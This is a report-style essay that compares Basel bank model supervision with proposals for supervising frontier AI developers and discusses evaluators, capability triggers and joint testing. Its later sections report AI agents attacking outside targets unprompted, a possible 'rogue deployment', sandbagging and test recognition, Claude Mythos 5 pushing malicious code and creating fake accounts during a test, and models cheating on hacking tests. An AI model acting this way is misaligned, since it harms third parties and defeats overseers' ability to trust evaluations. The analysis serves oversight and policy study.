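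Supervisors still backtest VaR because counting exceptions is much simpler than checking an average of rare losses, but VaR no longer determines capital. A model could estimate the 99% loss correctly and still badly underestimate the losses beyond it.

### Each trading desk has to qualify

Under the 1996 rules, a bank could pass its backtest even if one desk had a bad model, because the other desks' results hid the errors. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* now requires two tests of each desk as well as the test of the whole bank.

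In the desk's backtest, the bank compares a year of daily results with VaR at two levels. The desk loses its eligibility if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5%. An accurate model would average 2.5 and 6.25. The bank counts exceptions separately for actual and hypothetical results, both of which must exclude fees, and uses the higher count. A day with a missing figure counts as an exception, so a bank can't avoid an exception by failing to produce the figure.

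This test is lenient. Error rates in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* imply that a model whose 99% VaR covers only 97% of days would have 12 or fewer exceptions 96% of the time. Even one that covers 95% of days would do so 52% of the time.

Backtesting is also slow. JPMorgan's spreadsheet error probably halved the volatility in its Chief Investment Office's model. If returns are normally distributed, losses exceed a halved 99% VaR on about 12% of days, or 30 a year. At that rate, a desk that started with no exceptions would take about five months to reach 13. JPMorgan used the faulty model for less than four months and lost billions in that time.

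The profit-and-loss attribution test is harder to pass. Each day the bank calculates two results for the desk's unchanged positions. One is the hypothetical profit or loss, using the same pricing models as its daily accounts. The other is what the risk model says the positions should have gained or lost, given that day's market prices. If the risk model leaves something important out, the two will differ. The bank compares 250 days of both with two statistics:

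- **Spearman correlation:** the bank ranks the days by each result and measures how closely the rankings agree. A value of 1 means that they match exactly.
- **Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:** for any profit or loss, the bank calculates the share of days at or below it in each series. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares, so 0.10 means a gap of 25 days.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
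|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | And below 0.09 | Desk can use its model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | Desk keeps its model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Or above 0.12 | Desk must use the standardised approach |

A desk in the red zone can return to its model only after it reaches the green zone and has a year of acceptable backtests.

The test can penalise careful hedging. Suppose a desk's daily results have a standard deviation of $10 million, and the risk model's figures differ from them by a random error of $1 million. The correlation is about 0.99. If the desk hedges until its results vary by only $1 million and the model's error stays the same, the correlation drops to about 0.69 and the desk fails, even though it has removed 90% of its risk. This weakness matters because banks try to keep many trading desks well hedged.

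Desks that qualify to use internal models must account for at least 10% of the bank's market-risk requirement, or the bank may not use those models to calculate the requirement for any desk. The bank checks this every quarter.

The bank-wide multiplier now starts at 1.5. It rises to 1.70 at five exceptions in a year, 1.76 at six, 1.83 at seven, 1.88 at eight, 1.92 at nine and 2.00 at ten or more. The supervisor can add more for other faults. The starting multiplier and the increases are about half the 1996 values, so an exception raises a bank's requirement by about the same proportion as before. But the bank-wide test uses the higher of the two exception counts, so a bank can no longer lower its count by choosing which results to use.

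### Delays in Europe, and a different approach in America

The EU applied the new credit and operational-risk rules on 1 January 2025. It postponed the market-risk rules to 2026 and then to 2027, mainly because it did not want its banks to face them before their American competitors did. Britain delayed its whole package several times, finally to 1 January 2027, and delayed the part on market-risk models by another year.

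The US agencies proposed their version in 2023. It would have raised capital requirements at the affected banking groups by an estimated 16%, and the banks campaigned hard against it. A 2024 revision cut the estimated increase to 9% for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026 the agencies withdrew the 2023 plan and made a new proposal.

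The 2026 proposal would stop the nine largest and most international US banks from using internal models for credit and operational risk. They could use models only for approved trading desks. The proposal has no output floor, and a floor would have little left to limit.

Giving up the models affects these banks less than it would affect European ones. They currently calculate their capital requirements with and without models and must meet the stricter result. The agencies estimate, in figures reproduced by Debevoise, that the standardised approach requires $858 billion of common equity and the modelled approach $764 billion. The binding total is $860 billion, so the models hardly affect it.

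The estimates also show that models do not always give lower figures than fixed rules. For credit risk, the banks' models give RWA of $4.9 trillion, while the proposed weights give $6.2 trillion. For operational risk, however, the models give $1.7 trillion and the proposed formula gives $0.9 trillion. One likely reason is that the operational risk models still reflect the huge legal settlements that followed the 2008 crisis.

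The proposal alone would raise the banks' common equity requirements by 1.4%. Together with planned changes to stress tests and to the surcharge for the largest banks, it would lower them by 4.8%.

Banks' own judgements would still affect capital requirements in one place. A loan to a company that the bank itself rates as investment grade would have a 65% risk weight instead of 100%. For a $100 million loan, that lowers the capital required at 8% of RWA from $8 million to $5.2 million. The bank would have to use the ratings in its own decisions, validate them every year and compare them with outside information. Exaggerating a borrower's quality would lower the requirement only if it lifted the borrower into investment grade, so supervisors would know to check the ratings just above that line most carefully.

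The agencies had not issued a final rule by 6 December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected one shortly. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve's board was due to vote on 10 December.

### Banks give up their market-risk models

Many banks with permission to model market risk under the old rules have decided not to apply under the new ones, and others plan to model only some desks. A bank that uses models must also run the standardised calculation, collect evidence of real prices and test every desk. If a desk fails, its capital requirement can jump just when markets are turbulent and capital is scarce. The output floor also limits how much capital a model can save. If the bank with modelled RWA of 60 spent heavily on a trading model that cut this figure by another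 3, it would still have to use 72.5.

This is partly a success for supervisors. When a bank drops a weak model because it can't pass the tests, the tests have worked as intended, and supervisors can spend their time on the remaining models. The revised standardised approach also measures market risk in more detail than the 1996 version did.

But banks will also stop using good models for capital if the tests cost more than the models save. These banks still need risk models to manage their traders, but models that aren't used to calculate capital don't have to meet the supervisor's standards for that use. One original argument for internal models was that they would reward banks for measuring risk well. The tighter tests have reduced that reward for accurate and inaccurate models alike. As fewer banks use models for capital, supervisors also have fewer results to compare when they look for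 outliers.

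## Proposals to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised

Writers on AI began to recommend bank-style supervision for their own field while regulators were still cutting back banks' use of internal models. Most of them want a supervisor with the access to companies and the discretion that bank supervisors have. Only one of the main proposals also borrows the capital formula, in which a risk figure automatically changes what a company must do.

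### Licences, permanent teams and buffers

Wills makes the general argument in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI in 2025. He defines supervision by two features that he traces to banking. Officials have a right to information, so they can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question staff without opening a formal investigation, and they have discretion over how to respond. Under his proposal, the law would, for example, forbid a company to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless it accepted supervision. Officials would begin with regular reports and informal advice. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, order changes or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

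Wills leaves out the capital formula because he thinks rigid rules would soon be out of date and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Under his proposal, no figure that a developer reports would determine its obligations.

A more intensive version, dedicated continuous supervision, would assign a permanent team of officials to each leading developer. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people supervising each of the eight largest US banking groups. A team at an AI developer would read the evidence that the developer's own safety staff rely on, including logs of what the models do, and would sometimes repeat a test that gave a surprising result. Advocates argue that inspections timed to a model's release would miss models that a developer uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones. Such teams are expensive, but few would be needed, because only three to six American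 companies develop frontier AI.

This version takes nearly all its working methods from finance, including comparisons across companies and an international layer above the national supervisors. However, AI has no agreed measure of risk like VaR. Advocates see this as a reason to rely on officials' judgement, but it also gives officials less basis for holding a company to account.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a 2026 paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the proposal that borrows the formula. It covers AI systems that developers use in their own research and production. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass the reports to groups that can prepare defences. The required strength of a developer's safeguards would depend on Effective Compute-at-Risk, Cumulative Red-Team Hours (time that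 testers spend trying to make a model misbehave) and an Alignment Robustness Score. A developer that scaled up faster would automatically need stronger safeguards, much as a bank with more risk-weighted assets must hold more capital.

The paper also applies a lesson from the 2008 financial crisis, that reviewing one model at a time can miss risks building up across an industry. But it would validate the scheme through exercises, whereas banks test VaR against actual profits and losses every day. Like banks, developers would have an incentive to find flattering numbers, and red-team hours are especially easy to accumulate without finding any problems.

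### Evaluators inside the companies

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed an agency, modelled on aviation regulation, that could block AI models or pull them from the market, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that developers had to slow down because AI was speeding up AI research and because, that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. As a first step, Amodei wanted each developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trained them. He cited the supervisors who sometimes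 work inside banks as a precedent, and committed Anthropic to this step at once. His later steps were common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments.

His proposal would place evaluators inside AI developers, as examiners are placed inside banks, but without an examiner's authority. The evaluators would work for private organisations and could only investigate and report, whereas a bank examiner works for a public body that can restrict the bank.

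Anthropic started in October with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests the most capable models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and its criteria for evaluators include expertise, owning no shares in Anthropic and not depending on it financially. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had similarly pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

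The same month, someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some ideas, partly because those in the September essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that Anthropic had asked for too little.

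Amodei (2026) went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he still opposed a general pause. His outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced models. The legislation would let the government block risky training and would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

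The November outline adds the bank supervisor's power to refuse. It has no capital formula, but its waiting period would create the same incentive to measure a new model's improvement as small, because a developer would not have to wait if the model was only slightly stronger.

### Who can stop a developer, and who chooses the examiners

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC in September that bank examiners have far more power than the evaluators Amodei proposes would have. Examiners can order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth, force changes in its management and, in extreme cases, close it. She thinks that if an AI company picks its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they resemble an internal compliance department, which needs no government involvement. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*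 (2026) summarises CNBC's interviews.

Amodei's November outline would meet much of this objection if Congress enacted it. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, made the more modest argument that evaluators without a veto can still record a risk the developer missed, so that the developer has to make an informed decision before release. That has some value, though JPMorgan's risk systems recorded hundreds of limit breaches in early 2012 without stopping the trades.

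Hill also objected that no detailed legal framework defines what developers may not do, how much discretion evaluators have, or what follows from a serious finding. Wills sees discretion as an advantage in a fast-changing field, but he accepts that officials could use it arbitrarily and leave companies unsure how to comply. The Swiss supervisor spent eight years in court over one capital charge, which suggests Hill is right that supervision needs a firm legal basis, even if the law leaves officials room for judgement.

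Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned METR's independence, citing its ties to AI companies, its hiring of their former staff and the near absence of rotation requirements. A former Anthropic researcher had recently joined METR to work on embedded evaluation. Raji credited METR with being open about its contract to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but said the contract showed how OpenAI could set the scope of the work and decide what METR published. She wants a body independent of the companies to decide which auditors are qualified, what they may inspect and where they must report.

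Ziegler said that early access had not compromised his team, because developers wanted to know what was wrong. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, agreed that AI companies cannot be relied on to evaluate themselves and said Anthropic wanted to work with the government on a solution. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. This partly answers Raji, but she wants a stronger standard than one that industry helps to write.

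Christina Ho, a former member of the US board that oversees company auditors, noted that auditors face the same conflict, since the client pays them. US law can hold those auditors accountable. She was more worried that very few people can check an AI system and its outputs, as opposed to the process that produced the system.

Other critics fear that the leading companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Webster (2026), in *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, asks why the labs' plan benefits the frontrunners. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

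Hill's account of banking gives this some support, because continuous supervision is expensive and large firms can afford it more easily. Wills would limit supervision to companies building the most capable systems. That spares small firms, but a new competitor would come under supervision just as it began to threaten the incumbents. He also expects officials to risk becoming too deferential, as bank examiners do, because AI companies can pay much more than governments.

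### What exists in December 2026

AI developers already make the first judgement of their own models' risks. The leading companies publish policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. California and New York law requires them to publish such policies, along with system cards, which describe each model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic wants the law to require regular risk reports and outside reviews too. For now, a developer can largely decide for itself which capabilities call for safeguards and when its models have reached them.

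Outside checks have become more ambitious. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access in 2026 to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running on their own without people knowing. METR examined all four companies on the same question, much as bank supervisors compare banks, but it needed each company's agreement.

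National AI institutes also test models, mostly by agreement with the developers. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It said this supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of their cyber abilities. But if the institute thought a developer had rated a model too low, no British law would let it impose its view.

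In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI so that it can evaluate the most advanced models and measure how far AI is improving itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI's plan reads like a list of obligations, although many of them depend on steps the plan does not mention.

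The European Union has gone furthest in writing such supervision into law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much closer to a bank supervisor's than anything in Amodei's September plan.

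Oversight is weakest at the international level. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI institutes in November 2024, but China is not a founding member. The network's members have tested the same models together to compare methods, but the network cannot rule on whether a model has reached a capability trigger.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a plausible place to start because it created the FSB, but the compact is still a proposal. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).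 That could leave the UK institute without statutory powers for some time.

### METR and Anthropic's threshold

The closest an outsider has come to challenging a developer's own figures on a capability trigger concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes the trigger in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. It requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause.

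In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR's research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

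METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, and METR did not accuse it of altering any figures, but readers could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold.

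METR then examined the question itself, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 person-weeks, about as much as the FSB puts into one of its larger country reviews. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, but did not ask to use those models. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's AI for its analysis.

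The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests into one score. All the figures below except the last compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
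| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Staff's view of how much faster AI makes their own work | About 12 times |

The threshold of 2 is well within the range of uncertainty, so the index cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Suppose the index rose by an average of 10 points a year in the earlier period, by 12 a year in its fastest sustained stretch, and by 19 a year since. The speed-up is 1.9 relative to the average, the kind of comparison METR made, but about 1.6 relative to the fastest stretch, the comparison Anthropic's policy calls for.

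A general index can also miss progress that matters for research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that one model Anthropic kept for internal use scored only 1.5 points higher on AECI, about a month of progress, although the company found it noticeably better for internal work. He suspects that Anthropic did not train it in a wide range of skills.

The staff's figure of 12 comes from informal polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence, but it could still be consistent with an overall speed-up of 2. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out that progress depends on computing power as well as better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,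 speeding up only the researchers' work by a factor of 9 speeds up discoveries by a factor of 3, the square root of 9. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times as fast now that the easier ideas are gone.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to harder, more open-ended work.

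Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where the important redactions were. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto a review altogether under an earlier arrangement, though Anthropic removed nothing from that review.

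Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR but admitted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that the access required redactions but urged Congress to obtain the full report. Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential, but the officials who read those findings can order the bank to act.

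METR published its assessment on 5 November. That week Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

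METR's work may have hastened that statement, but Anthropic had the same data and was already warning investors, who can sue over misleading filings. By relying on expectations, the company could declare the threshold met without conceding that its August figure had been wrong. METR had shown the public how close that figure was to the threshold, but it had no power to force the declaration.

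## Which parts of the banking system would work for AI capability triggers

A bank uses its risk model to estimate the risk of a portfolio. The counterpart in AI is the developer's evaluation, which measures the AI model. If AI oversight copied the banking system, a developer would evaluate its own model, a national AI institute would approve and challenge the evaluation method, and an international body would review disputed methods. Some parts of bank supervision would carry over easily, but others depend on things that the AI field lacks.

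### Few results to check against

Banks can check a trading model against about 250 daily results a year, but an evaluation that finds no dangerous capability in an AI model may never be checked against any. If the developer keeps the AI model in-house, or nobody tries to misuse it, nothing happens whether the evaluation was right or wrong.

Suppose evaluations miss a dangerous capability 5% of the time, and developers evaluate 20 models that have one. The chance that the evaluations catch all 20 is

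0.95^20 = 36%.

Regulators would then see a perfect record from a method that fails one time in twenty. By contrast, a VaR model that fails on 5% of days has only a 0.5% chance of staying in the green zone for a year, by the Basel Committee's figures. Regulators would need to check the method on 59 AI models to have a 95% chance of seeing even one miss.

The Committee uses the same probabilities to set the zones for smaller samples, but a method that misses too often can still easily avoid the red zone. With 20 results and a tolerated error rate of 1%, yellow would start at one miss and red at three, so a method with a 5% miss rate would avoid red 92% of the time. Even after 20 results with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, according to the upper bound that Pluto and Tasche devised for loans without defaults.

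Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that all 20 models have the capability and that every miss is discovered. If only five of the 20 have it, the chance of recording no misses rises to 77%. Developers that use the same tests will also tend to miss the same things.

An institute could create its own results by training a model to have a dangerous skill and hide it, then counting how often evaluators find it. This would test evaluators only on the kinds of hiding that the institute had thought of. A more practical substitute is to inspect the testing method. ECB inspectors found thousands of faults in banks' models by reading the calculations and data, without waiting for borrowers to default. An institute could read a developer's test records in the same way.

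### A common unit, margins and floors

Bank supervisors can add up very different risks because banks express them all in money. AI capability scores have no common unit, so a hacking score can't be added to a biology score, and nobody can convert either into expected harm. The three measures in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* would supply numbers, but the paper only sketches a plan for validating them. A capability trigger doesn't need a common unit the way a capital ratio does, because countries only have to agree on a threshold for one capability at a time.

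Keeping that threshold meaningful is harder. A 99% VaR is defined the same way now as in 1996, but AI tests become less informative as models improve. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two new OpenAI models beat the British institute's most difficult simulated network. A test that every new model passes cannot show which of them is more dangerous, so countries would have to keep replacing the tests and agreeing on new thresholds. They would also need tasks that developers have not seen. The US standards agency, NIST, has a new platform that will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

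Conservative multipliers would transfer well. The Basel Committee had banks multiply VaR by three to allow for imperfect models. Countries could similarly set a trigger below the level of capability they consider dangerous. The margin would need to be wide, because results depend heavily on how testers count successes. A model that succeeds at a hacking task in 30% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time, if the attempts are independent. It would fall below a 50% trigger if testers measured success per attempt, but exceed it if they measured success within ten attempts, which is the more relevant measure when an attacker can keep trying.

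A floor would be a rule that no test result could override, such as requiring strict security for any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Such a floor is easy to enforce but crude, because better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power.

### Approving the evaluation method

A bank needs permission before it can use its model to calculate capital, but the United States does not even require AI developers to take the government's tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August. According to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the White House is not publishing it, so outsiders cannot judge the method.

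The closest thing to an agreed method comes from the international network of AI institutes, which has ten members, including the United States. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and bring out a model's full ability. But the guidance is advice to outside evaluators, and the network still has to agree on how to test agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. NIST (2026) said that the US institute, CAISI, would advocate for American interests in the network's discussions.

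Approval is complicated by the need to keep test questions secret, since a developer that knows them can train its model on them. Banks pose less of a problem because they gain little from knowing the formula for counting exceptions. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods while withholding the most sensitive details. An institute could therefore publish the procedure it had approved and keep the tasks secret.

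Michael Hsu, who led the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency until February 2025, raised a more basic objection in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). He argues that standard validation does not work on AI models, because a bank's risk model can only estimate risk, whereas a generative AI model can do things nobody programmed it to do. He compares validation and AI evaluations to golf and baseball, which both involve hitting a ball with a stick but require different skills.

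Hsu was writing about banks that use AI, not about capability triggers. For a trigger, the institute would validate the evaluation, which is a narrower task than validating the AI model. It would check whether models that score high have the capability and models that score low lack it. But a reliable check requires data on outcomes, and there is little of it, so his doubts still apply. He also warns against putting different risks under one label, as regulators did when they treated all AAA-rated securities alike before 2008. "Below the trigger" could similarly group together models that pose different risks.

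### Penalties and speed

Five exceptions in a year raise a bank's market-risk requirement by about 13%. A halt in training is nearly all or nothing, so it is much harder to impose on uncertain evidence.

Suppose halting training does 1 unit of harm whether or not the model is dangerous, and ignoring a dangerous model does 10. A regulator that can only order a halt should do so when the probability of danger exceeds 10%. Suppose it can also order a milder measure, such as keeping the model in-house under close monitoring, which does 0.1 units of harm and prevents half the harm from a dangerous model. The regulator should then impose the milder measure when the probability exceeds 2%, and order a halt only above 18%. The milder measure lets the regulator act on weaker evidence and halt training less often.

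Bank supervisors rarely withdraw permission to use a risk model, but they often impose capital floors and add-ons. For AI, the steps before a halt could include stronger security, limits on internal use and a delay before the next training run. But these partial measures work only while the developer controls the model, so they may prevent little harm if the danger is that the model will escape or be stolen.

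Supervisors of AI would also have to work much faster than bank supervisors. The EU allows six months for a joint decision on a bank's model, and the Basel Committee takes about a year to assess a country's rules. AI developers release new models months apart, so a decision could arrive after the developer had replaced the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that rapid development and the soaring cost of computing were putting pressure on evaluators. The British institute also lost time when it paused its highest-risk hacking tests after agents attacked real people during an evaluation. It reported the incident on 4 August and could resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

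Under the ECB's 2026 reform, a bank can start using a changed model before the inspection, but it cannot take most of the capital saving until the inspectors have finished. A similar rule would be useful for AI. A developer could use a new model at once, under the restrictions that would apply if the model had reached the trigger. Because the restrictions would last until the review ended, the developer would have a reason to supply evidence quickly. But if they included a halt in training, a slow institute could stop a harmless project for months.

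### Joint tests by national institutes

When the Basel Committee had 17 banks run the same portfolio through their own models, the highest capital requirement was about three times the lowest. In AI, several national institutes sometimes evaluate the same model together, as their network did in November 2024 and February 2025. One of these exercises tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

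The third and latest was the largest, and the network published the full results in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). For the part on hacking, the institutes of Britain, the EU and Australia tested two open-source models on two public sets of tasks. They gave each model ten attempts at every task and used a shared basic set-up. Each institute then varied settings such as the instructions or the available tools. Average success rates with the standard instructions were:

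| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 harder tasks) | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Intercode (79 easier tasks) | 67.5% | 56.5% |

The choice of test mattered far more than anything else. Both models would have reached a 50% trigger on one set of tasks, and neither would have on the other. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect. More random output made Model E less successful but hardly affected Model F, although the institutes' online summary swaps these two results. Model E reached its text limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes.

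Other results show how a test can understate ability. On Intercode, each model solved about half the tasks only on some attempts, so a single attempt would have been unreliable. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* also reports that the models ran into software faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. These faults may have lowered their scores, although the models could still have solved those tasks another way.

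Singapore led a separate part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The two models in this part behaved safely in 46% and 23% of tests on average. Two other AI models also judged the results. They disagreed with human reviewers 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient than the reviewers for most languages. Automated scoring would speed up reviews, but these judges were not accurate enough to decide a close case.

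The exercise was good preparation for a trigger, but it did not test how institutes would handle a dispute. The three institutes in the hacking part agreed on a set-up first, while the banks in the Basel exercise each used their own approved model. Institutes would learn more about their likely disagreements if each tested the same advanced model in its own way and they then examined why the results differed. The American institute was not among the listed participants, though the others used its version of Cybench. It would also need to take part, because many of the leading developers are American.

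Comparisons between companies are less developed. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to probe each other's released models for weaknesses. EU bank supervisors do not depend on such agreements, because the law requires banks to take part in comparisons every year.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a loan portfolio under supervisory examination, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which UK AISI calls evaluation awareness. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models can deliberately underperform on capability tests (sandbagging).

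Sandbagging is worse than ordinary error because repeating the test does not remove it. Suppose a test misses 5% of dangerous models at random. Two independent tests would together miss only 0.25%. But if 10% of dangerous models recognise every test and hide their ability, and the rest are still missed at random, two tests would miss 10.2% and a hundred would miss 10%.

National institutes have recorded cases of models detecting that they were being tested, though this did not always make the models look safer. In the fraud and leaks tests, reviewers of the English results found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to detect that the setting was simulated. Some agents carried out a harmful task while warning against doing so in the real world.

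The most serious case came in July 2026, when the British institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

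*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models and advised evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is simulated. This advice is sensible because a model's mistaken belief would otherwise excuse almost anything it did in a test.

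XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being tested. A developer and a supervisor can therefore study the same behaviour and still disagree about whether the risk has fallen.

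Models can also cheat on tests, which may make them look more capable than they are. All five advanced models in a UK AISI study tried to get around the rules of hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's systems. UK AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may have missed some.

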